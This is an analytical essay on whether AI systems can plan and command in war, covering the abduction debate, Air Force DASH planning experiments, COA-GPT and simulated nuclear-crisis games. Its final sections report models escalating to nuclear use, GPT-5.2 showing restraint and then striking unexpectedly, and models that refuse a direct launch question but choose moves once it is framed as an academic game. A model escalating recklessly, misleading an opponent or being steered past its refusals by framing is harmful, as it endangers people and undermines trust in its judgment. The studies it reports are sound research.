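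Machine learning is inductive in the sense that training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. This doesn't show that the finished model can only generalise from examples. Officers also learn from experience and past campaigns, and that doesn't make them incapable of abduction. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could reply that officers understand causes, while a language model has only learned which words tend to go together.

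Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to perform abduction, because people wrote the training texts and put their own reasoning into them. Even if this is correct, the commander benefits just as much from an output that mentions the pier whether the model reasoned its way there or imitated people who do. Her concern is how often such suggestions are right. Floridi and colleagues point out that nothing in the process ties the output directly to the truth, and they say that people must examine it critically.

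In a note to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen also argue that undecidability is the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every possible case, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such problems. War may well be at least as complex. But a commander needs a good answer to the case in front of her, and undecidability doesn't rule that out. It also doesn't favour human commanders, since they have no general procedure either.

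Pfaff takes the opposite view from Hunter and Bowen, calling AI-enabled systems "particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning". In his invented example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles as odd because they are too widely spaced for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then set the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. Pfaff lists generating explanations among the machine's tasks, but in this example the soldiers do that, while the machine detects the anomaly and helps to test their explanations.

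### What recent models can do

The dispute is partly empirical, and researchers have tested language models on abduction for several years. In one common test, a model reads the beginning and end of a short story and chooses which of two events better explains what happened in between. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports that an early language model chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same kind of question, and the best scored 93% to 94%. They used only 50 stories, so this result could easily be off by three or four points, and some of the stories may have been in the models' training data. Even so, the best models now do about as well as people on this test. Developers achieved this largely by using more data and computing power, which Hunter and Bowen said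 could not close the gap.

Choosing between two supplied explanations is easier than coming up with one, but abduction involves both, and the commander first needs someone to think of the pier. Salimi and colleagues found that telling a model to write out its reasoning helped when it had to connect several pieces of evidence, but often made its answers worse when it had to come up with its own explanation.

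Salimi and colleagues also tested whether models revise their conclusions as evidence arrives. In each of 50 cases, a model had to name the group behind a cyberattack, and it could change its answer after each of four to six rounds of evidence. The models rarely abandoned their first hypothesis. Confirmation bias leads commanders into the same error. But the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for one model where it couldn't be switched off. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

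*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models, including reasoning models such as GPT-5, ask for the information they need. The models were given problems in fields such as logic and medicine, with one or more necessary facts missing. In the logic problems, they almost always noticed that something was missing, but they tended to underestimate how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model picked out exactly the right facts in more than 40% of those problems, and telling the models how many to look for helped only modestly. The models solved the problems once they had the facts, so their weakness was in working out what to ask for.

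A model's bad first question did little harm if its next one was good. But in medical problems, where one finding determines which test should come next, models gave fewer correct answers if they asked in the wrong order, even when they eventually collected every fact. In games of Twenty Questions, they eliminated most of the possibilities quickly but had trouble separating the last few. An intelligence officer faces the same problem when only two explanations of the enemy's movements remain.

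The study is still closer to the case of the mines than to that of the pier because, except in Twenty Questions, the models chose from a list of facts they could request, so someone had already thought of every question. Huang and colleagues say future work should cover missing rules and unknown constraints. They also treated every answer as equally easy to get, whereas a brigade may have to risk a patrol for one and only open a file for another.

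Models often don't ask ordinary users for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases. Models with more than 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training) did not clearly do better than models with 8 billion, so size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. The paper partly attributes the problem to training that rewards direct answers, and developers could change that training.

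Asking for missing information helps some AI systems more than others. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let AI agents ask the user for them. On a set of programming problems, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points, to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% without asking and did no better when it could ask. *AM-Bench* (2026), which covers 20,160 runs on 48 tasks, found that different kinds of missing information led to different kinds of failure. A system that asks sensibly about a missing deadline may therefore still overlook a missing constraint.

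These results count against assuming that a system that answers questions well will also ask the right ones. They don't show that staffs do better, because Huang and colleagues did not test military officers on the same problems. The Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, which suggests that the human standard may not be high.

### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

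Wilcox and Metcalf describe a military exercise in which neither the students nor their AI system raised the subject of Taiwan. On 1 July 2025, US Army strategists taking their basic course had to develop American policy positions in response to a Chinese cyberattack. They had access to Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI. The students eventually proposed a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator then remarked that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

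Wilcox and Metcalf say that Donovan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o only when they describe a second game, on 18 July, in which a team trusted a flawed machine-generated plan. Donovan probably used GPT-4o in the 1 July game too, and much stronger models have since been released. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the evidence from both games as "anecdotal and experiential".

They nevertheless conclude that the system failed at abduction because of how generative AI is designed, and that no amount of prompting would overcome this limit. They reason that the system had no cause to treat Taiwan as relevant, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it.

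The exercise doesn't support so strong a claim. Taiwan is hardly an unprecedented subject, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on a great deal of writing about China's claim to it. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone asked Donovan what the proposals had left out, so the exercise doesn't show whether the system was unable to raise Taiwan or simply wasn't asked. It also isn't a clear case of abduction in Peirce's sense, because there was no surprising fact to explain, only a consideration that everyone had overlooked.

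The students also missed Taiwan, so neither they nor the machine did better in the exercise. The result doesn't support premise 2, but it also doesn't show that people have an ability the machine lacks. The facilitator noticed the omission by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is induction.

A headquarters could routinely have software list what a plan leaves out. A current model would quite possibly include Taiwan in a list of twenty omissions, or a damaged pier in a list of twenty ways to lose a bridge. The staff would then have to give each of the other nineteen items a probability and a payoff before the program could rank it against the mines. Every false alarm that ranked too high would use up a scout.

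## Tests of AI planners against human planners

Premise 3 is that AI systems choose better courses of action than commanders and staffs do. The best-known public evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In each, software teams spend about two weeks building AI tools for a narrow task, and air battle managers try them in a simulated fight. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation and prepare options for more senior officers, so their work is closer to a staff's than a commander's.

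### Faster, with about as many errors

In DASH 1, held in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force coding team built software to help battle managers identify their options for dealing with something that appears in the battle, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then through a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, at about the same error rate.

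Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, but it may have contributed, because the run with the software came second and the battle managers had been helping the developers during the event. Henley doesn't mention a comparison group that repeated the exercise without the software, which would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

Henley writes for an Air Force public affairs office and is the main official source for the whole series. The articles give headline results, mostly in the words of the officers in charge, but not the underlying data.

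In DASH 2, held in July 2025, participants had to pick the best available weapon system for each target. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on a visit to the experiment, a battle manager explains that this takes people a long time because they may have to find weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link for a single strike. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of humans alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley says the software was about as accurate as humans.

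Officers have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software was sixteen times faster. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to write ten. That makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. The two officers were presumably timing different things.

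Claude also said that some of the software's plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of 300 options for one target would be invalid. The software ranked its options, so a battle manager wouldn't have to read all 300, but she would need to know that the top ones were sound.

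A longer list can still contain something valuable that people would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. If it can observe the target as well and arrive in time, the satellite plan dominates the aircraft plan, because it is safer and no worse in any other way. Premise 3 depends on this kind of improvement. However, Mucheberger also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so a space officer sitting beside him might have suggested the satellite too.

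### The result of 97% against 48%

Advocates of AI planning are most likely to cite the figures from DASH 3, held in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team built software to generate complete courses of action, while battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on the same kind of problem by hand. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after their own bases were attacked. Others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted.

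Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying that the software was "up to 90% faster", although cutting 19 minutes to under one would save about 95%. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs that a model presents as correct.

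The Air Force had said that the software in DASH 1 and DASH 2 made errors at a rate similar to humans. The large difference in quality therefore appears in only one of the three experiments, and the Air Force has published it for only one of the systems tested in that experiment.

### What "viable and tactically valid" means

According to War on the Rocks, the phrase essentially means that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Ohlund said the systems considered fuel, time, routes, risk and which aircraft should fly together. A plan to bomb a radar station would fail this test if the bombers didn't have enough fuel to get home, or if the aircraft meant to jam the radar arrived after the bombers.

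This is useful to measure because the best plan has to be one that can work. If half of a headquarters' plans really failed for such reasons, software that caught the errors could save lives.

But many plans can pass the test, and it doesn't rank them. If the brigade's bridge plan and pontoon plan were both feasible, a grader would mark both as valid, which wouldn't help the commander choose between them. A plan with correct fuel and timing may also be the one the enemy expects, and lead the brigade into an ambush. A valid plan may even work against the purpose of the war, for example by destroying a port that the government needs intact for a peace settlement.

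Software can therefore produce a higher share of valid plans than a human staff and have a worse best plan. Suppose a staff writes two plans. One would fail because a tanker aircraft would arrive too late, and the other has an 80% chance of success. Software writes 100 plans, of which 97 could work, but none has more than a 60% chance of success. The staff scores 50% for validity and the software 97%, yet the commander should choose the staff's valid plan if everything else is equal. Nothing published about DASH 3 shows that this happened, but nobody could tell from the validity scores if it had.

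The measure also applies to drafts, which staffs normally check before anyone acts on them. If each human plan had an independent 48% chance of being valid, at least one of three plans would be valid 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). A staff might then find a valid plan by war-gaming all three. The true figure would probably be lower because errors are seldom fully independent, and the same misreading of a fuel table can invalidate all three plans.

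First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", meaning good starting points that people still had to improve. This is compatible with the score of 97%, because a workable plan can still need a lot of improvement.

### How fair the comparison was

Ohlund described several limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He had deliberately put the battle managers under pressure and outside their normal training. Most had trained for air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved land, sea, space and cyber forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The battle managers also worked with unclassified imitations of the networks and data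 they normally use.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of how well each missile and jammer worked. Ohlund said that "the computer does not forget", whereas people often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure.

An advocate of AI could reply that people in war are also tired and face unfamiliar problems, so software that handles those problems better has an advantage. This is a good argument for giving battle managers the software. It is a weaker argument that the software would outperform a full joint headquarters, which has naval, space and electronic warfare specialists. The group that scored 48% was made up mostly of air specialists and had little of that help.

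The company behind the 97% score had prepared the briefing for its software. According to Ohlund, it had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages. People did this work in advance, so the time of under a minute presumably excludes it. In a permanent system, much of the preparation would be done only once and serve thousands of plans. But an unexpected problem might involve data that nobody had prepared, and preparing it would delay the plan.

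The graders may have affected the result too. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither Ohlund nor Henley explains how, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software. A grader who expects the software to do well may overlook a small fault in its plan but mark down the same fault in a human one. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Graders therefore had fewer chances than in a real operation to catch weather-related errors, such as the subtle one Claude described from DASH 2.

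The published results don't include the number of plans graded, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A human score of 48% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way if it means 12 of 25 plans were valid, but about 6 points if it means 120 of 250. At 19 minutes per plan, a team would finish about three in an hour, so the human sample may well have been small.

The experiment also put the software at a disadvantage by giving its developers only about two weeks, which Claude said after DASH 2 was too little time to build in all the necessary checks. AI models have also improved since September 2025. A system built over a year on a current model might do better than the best one in DASH 3, with much less manual preparation.

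### Picking the best of several systems

Comparing the best of several AI systems with typical human performance exaggerates the difference between software and people, even if every grader is fair. A system's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, such as whether the problems suit it, so the highest-scoring system is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

Suppose that six systems are equally good and that each truly produces valid plans 85% of the time. Graders mark 30 plans from each. One system might get 24 right and another 28, purely by chance. The typical variation in one system's score (the standard deviation) is:

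√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 30) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

On average, the highest of six such scores is about 1.27 standard deviations above the true rate. That is about 8 points, so the top score will average about 93% even though no system's true rate is above 85%. The top-scoring system also has roughly a one in four chance of getting at least 29 of its 30 plans right, a score of about 97% or more.

The effect shrinks as the graders mark more plans:

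| Plans graded per system | True validity of every system | Average top score of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 97% |
| 30 | 85% | 93% |
| 300 | 85% | 88% |

These systems are invented, and the real ones may have differed greatly in quality. The DASH 3 winner had unusually well-prepared data, so it may really have been better than the rest. Testing it again on new problems would show how much of its score was luck.

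But luck can't explain most of the difference between 97% and 48%. If all six systems had a true rate of 48% valid plans and graders marked 30 plans from each, the top score would average only about 60%. The result is good evidence that at least one system produced valid plans more often than the people did under the test's conditions, but weak evidence that its true rate is 97%.

The human score of 48% is an average, which could hide large differences between teams. For example, six teams scoring 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 35% and 23% would average 48%. If those were the scores, the best AI system's 97% would compare with 80% for the best human team. The Air Force hasn't published scores for the individual human teams or the other AI systems, so outsiders can't compare the best system with the best team or the average scores of the two groups.

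### Joining the steps together

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in developing an executable plan. Errors accumulate across those steps. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time, its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would contain no errors.

In May 2026, the Air Force tested tools for three linked steps in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory successfully passed data between the tools, which different companies had built. This is a useful engineering result because a headquarters could replace one weak tool without replacing the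 whole system.

Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task before using the software and completed five or six in that time with it. This is one participant's account, but this five- to sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1. Both are far below Claude's 400-fold figure, probably because they include the time people spend reading, checking and deciding.

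The MASH results published so far don't show whether the plans were better. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a large gain in speed, as before. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in MASH, said the quality of the plans rose during the second week. But the battle managers were giving feedback on the software to developers sitting behind them, so both the software and its users had improved by then.

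Another DASH took place in July 2026. Its task, Henley writes in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, was to automate recommendations for action against targets and to generate courses of action quickly. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force) during the simulation. Henley reports that vendors and operators could see measurements of each run as it happened, but gives no accuracy figures.

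Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must "weigh trade-offs" and decide without a perfect answer. Such problems resemble command more than checking fuel and routes does, but they are harder to grade because the best answer depends on how the trade-offs are weighed.

### Planning against a simulated enemy

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested how plans fare when carried out, which a validity score doesn't measure. The tests used a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner, also called COA-GPT, commanded 16 units that had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. It ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and received extracts from military doctrine and the positions of all the units.

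The scoring gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost. Working from text alone and without human help, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, which had needed long training for the scenario. COA-GPT's best version still had a mean score 3.4% below that of a human expert, who lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

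The expert could redirect units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which the unit followed until the end. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this helps explain COA-GPT's higher losses. The result therefore doesn't show that the expert was the better planner, and COA-GPT might have won with the same freedom to change its orders.

COA-GPT scored highest after a person gave it feedback that supplied a good part of the plan. In one comment, the person told it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. In another, the person told it to send only the scout to one bridge and to divide most of the remaining force into two groups, each attacking enemy artillery.

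The sample was also smaller than it looks. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version and ran each plan ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the same plan gives similar results each time, so the 50 runs provide little more information than one run of each plan would. The enemy was also easy to predict, because its ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

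The scoring also contains value judgments. Losing a friendly unit to destroy an enemy one leaves the score unchanged, and the score does not include civilians.

Both models and planning software have improved since 2024, so a score 3.4% below the expert's is weak evidence of what a current system would achieve. COA-GPT is still a valuable example of how to test planners, because it measured what happened when units carried out a plan against an opponent.

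### A claim from a vendor

The figure for Thunderforge, a planning system for large military headquarters, comes from the company that builds it. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the system, which also uses software from Anduril and Microsoft. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that US Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy.

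Scale AI claims in an advertisement for its e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, that its AI agents cut planning time by 36%, and it promises results from the Pacific and European commands. This claim is much more modest than those from the DASH experiments, and it may be closer to what happens when a whole headquarters uses the software, since people there still have to hold meetings and get approval.

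Scale AI's advertisement doesn't explain how the company measured the saving or which tasks it compared, and the company obviously benefits from a high figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures time saved, not the quality of the plan. A staff could use the extra 3.6 days to test more plans and find a better one, or it could issue the same plan sooner.

### Making plans and choosing between them

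The Air Force's own researchers do not conclude from DASH that AI can replace human planners. Frost, a research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that in her opinion AI won't replace battle managers but can "augment" them by letting them consider more options faster. She added that the people who tried the tools said they would love to have them tomorrow. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself.

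Frost also expects people and software together to outperform either alone. To test this, the Air Force would have to grade plans made by people, by software and by both together on the same problems. The published quality scores for DASH 3 cover only people and software separately, so her prediction, though plausible, is unproven.

Ohlund compares the battle manager to a staff officer, who must "package the options for the general", and says he wants computers to do that work. In DASH 2, the software came closer to choosing for the commander, because it ranked its options according to the commander's intent. However, the Air Force hasn't published any measure of how often the top-ranked option was the best one.

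The tests therefore support premise 3 only for part of a staff's work. They give good evidence that software can draft many workable plans much faster than battle managers can, and some evidence that a well-prepared system makes fewer errors about fuel, timing and forces. But premise 3 is that AI systems *choose* better courses of action, and none of these experiments shows that. A system like the best one in DASH 3 might give the brigade commander the bridge plan and the pontoon plan within a minute, with every fuel calculation correct, but she would still have to choose between them.

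## Whether test results would hold in war

Premise 4 is that the superiority AI systems show in tests would hold in war. An advocate has to argue roughly that a system planned better than people on a set of test problems, that the problems of war resemble those test problems, and that the system would therefore plan better than people in war. Even if the DASH figures are exactly right, the conclusion depends on that resemblance.

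An AI system could outscore a human staff in exercises but do worse in war if war brings more unfamiliar problems. Suppose the system produces a good plan for 97% of familiar problems and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while the staff manages 70% and 60%. In an exercise where 95% of the problems are familiar, the system scores 94% and the staff about 70%. In a war where only 30% are familiar, the system scores 57% and the staff 63%. They tie when about 43% of the problems are familiar. A system that also beat the staff on unfamiliar problems would score higher with any mix, so a useful test would report results for the two kinds separately.

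### Go and a campaign

AlphaGo's victories show that software can master a problem with far too many possibilities to calculate. Simpson estimates that a Go player has about 250 possible moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 turns. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, played itself 4.9 million times and then beat the original AlphaGo 100–0.

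This kind of practice works because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. A stone has the same effect in a practice game as in a championship. A military campaign differs in several ways:

| | Go | A military campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and fully known | Change with new weapons, allies and political limits |
| Information | Both players see the whole board | Each side hides its forces and stages false ones |
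| Aim | Surround more territory than the opponent | Disputed, and often revised during the war |
| Practice | Millions of complete games | Exercises against stand-ins, and a few wars that all differ |
| Feedback | A definite result for every game | Nobody learns how the rejected plan would have gone |

Software can win games that involve hidden information and bluffing. Simpson notes that a program called Libratus routinely beats people at poker, and that OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team battle game in which players can't see everything, beats teams of professionals. But poker is played with a known deck, whereas an enemy in war can use a weapon that the other side didn't know existed.

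Developers can also give an AI military planner millions of practice runs in a simulator, but it learns how to win in the simulator. Simpson describes an AI pilot that beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The AI favoured head-on gun attacks, in which two aircraft fly straight at each other. Human pilots avoid these attacks because the shot is very hard and a collision is likely, and their training rules forbid them. Simpson leaves open how well the result predicts real air combat. If the simulator is slightly inaccurate about how long the pilot has to fire and turn away, the tactic that won every simulated fight could destroy both aircraft in a real one.

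### Where automation works

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay argues that AI's commercial success is a poor guide to war because automation depends on institutions that supply good data and settled goals. A ride-sharing company can automate route-finding and billing because it has standardised maps and records of many earlier trips, and it knows that the customer wants to reach an address.

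Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning:

| The task suits machine learning if | Lindsay's assessment of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Rarely true, because hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of past examples exist | Exercises supply some for tactical tasks, but every war has unique features |
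| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are ambiguous, contested and changing |
| It needs no long reasoning from common sense or background knowledge | Most command decisions depend on both |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders have to justify decisions, sometimes at a court martial |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, but less so in a hostage rescue or nuclear operation |
| The thing to be learned changes slowly | Both sides innovate constantly, as they did even in the trenches of the First World War |
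| It needs no dexterity or mobility | War is physically demanding, and systems need constant repair |

Some of these objections have weakened. Language models now handle long chains of reasoning and general knowledge far better than the systems Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had in mind, and software that only writes plans doesn't need physical dexterity. Contested goals and changing enemies remain problems, because neither comes from a weakness in the software.

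Lindsay expects automation in war to work best where the armed forces' own standards, forms and procedures are strongest, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. If he is right, premise 4 is plausible for scheduling fuel deliveries behind the lines but much less so for deciding whether to rush the bridge.

He also revives an objection from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. Its designers had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change both in an actual attack. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the Navy sometimes sent programmers to its ships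 by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

A land campaign can last months, so engineers could repair a planning system between battles. Parnas's objection therefore applies most strongly to the first days of a war, and to any mistake so large that no later repair would help.

### Generals also train on exercises

An advocate of AI command can reply that no human general has fought the next war either. Officers learn from exercises, history and earlier campaigns, and they too can prepare for the wrong enemy. Armies give an officer a brigade without proof that she will succeed in the next war, so it seems unfair to demand such proof from software.

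This is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI command only because nobody has tried it in a major war. But it doesn't establish premise 4, that the machine would stay ahead. In the invented figures above, both the staff and the system did worse on unfamiliar problems, but the system's score fell much further. Armies also have long records of how officers trained in peacetime performed once war began, but no comparable record for AI commanders.

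Researchers could measure part of the difference by changing the map, the rules or the enemy's equipment halfway through an exercise and comparing how far each side's performance drops. The Air Force's July 2026 experiment included one element of this approach, changing rules of engagement.

### An enemy who learns

Simpson considers the objection that a commander wouldn't have to trust an AI system blindly, because she would have trained with it many times and would know its record. He agrees that this would help, but argues that a planning system's usefulness depends on how accurately it predicts what the enemy will do, and a force fights its actual enemy only on operations. The enemy also changes its tactics and equipment in response, so the commander has to keep asking whether the system's record still applies.

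Suppose a planning system has learned that enemy vehicles leave a town before 80% of retreats and 10% of ambushes. If a retreat and an ambush are equally likely beforehand, seeing vehicles leave raises the chance of a retreat from 50% to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9). An enemy who discovers this can send vehicles out of town before 80% of its ambushes. Departing vehicles are then equally common before retreats and ambushes, so the true chance of a retreat remains 50% when they leave. The system will keep estimating 89% until someone corrects it or it learns from new cases.

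The enemy could discover the habit by moving trucks on several nights and watching where the brigade's drones go. Human commanders also have habits that an enemy can exploit, but the enemy has to learn each commander's habits separately, while a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool the others.

Lindsay expects enemies to corrupt the data that AI systems use and to move the fighting to places and targets outside the systems' training. Frequent retraining would help correct outdated patterns, but it would also let the enemy influence what the systems learn, since the enemy partly controls the events in the new data. Software might still detect sooner than a busy staff that a sign had stopped working, but it would need several cases to establish this reliably, and the brigade could lose a company in each one.

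### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. The models act as national leaders rather than brigade commanders, but unlike DASH, some of these games test how a model behaves when an opponent responds to its choices.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies, from 2024, of models that developers have since replaced. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

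In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

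Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The first figure may be too high, because he appears to count as "use" every action he rated above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those are threats. But the models did escalate readily. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing.

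GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In six games without one, it crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use once and never won. In eight games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six. Testing it only without deadlines would have given a badly misleading picture of how it played with them.

Its opponents made that mistake. In one game, by Payne's account, GPT-5.2 showed a pattern of restraint over 18 turns. On the final turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. The models' forecasts were often fairly accurate. Claude's were the best of the three, missing by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But about 6% of Claude's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and a few errors that large can decide a game or a war.

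### How far the set-up drives the result

Payne's games gave a model trying to win good reason to escalate. The rules awarded territory to the side that chose the more extreme action, and the most serious nuclear threats counted in full only after one side had crossed the threshold for nuclear use. According to one briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and story.

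The rules also included random accidents, which could push a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher. Accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, according to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, and Payne's account confirms this. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the game ended before it could respond to the accident.

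Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide evidence about the models rather than about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the books and articles in their training data. Writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their enemies. These are good reasons not to treat the games as forecasts of human wars, but premise 4 is about how AI systems would perform, so it needs evidence about the models.

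No one appears to have published a replication of Payne's tournament. The closest later work is a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the countries and wording. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

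Payne's 95% can't be compared directly with the figure of under 2%, because it is a share of whole games rather than of single choices. The two players made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). Differences in scoring, briefings and whether there was an opponent may explain much of the remaining gap.

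Jensen and colleagues also measured how much the set-up affected the models' answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

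Models' recommendations can also change with details that should make no difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis and varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine models also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all of them chose a move when the researchers presented the decision as part of an academic game.

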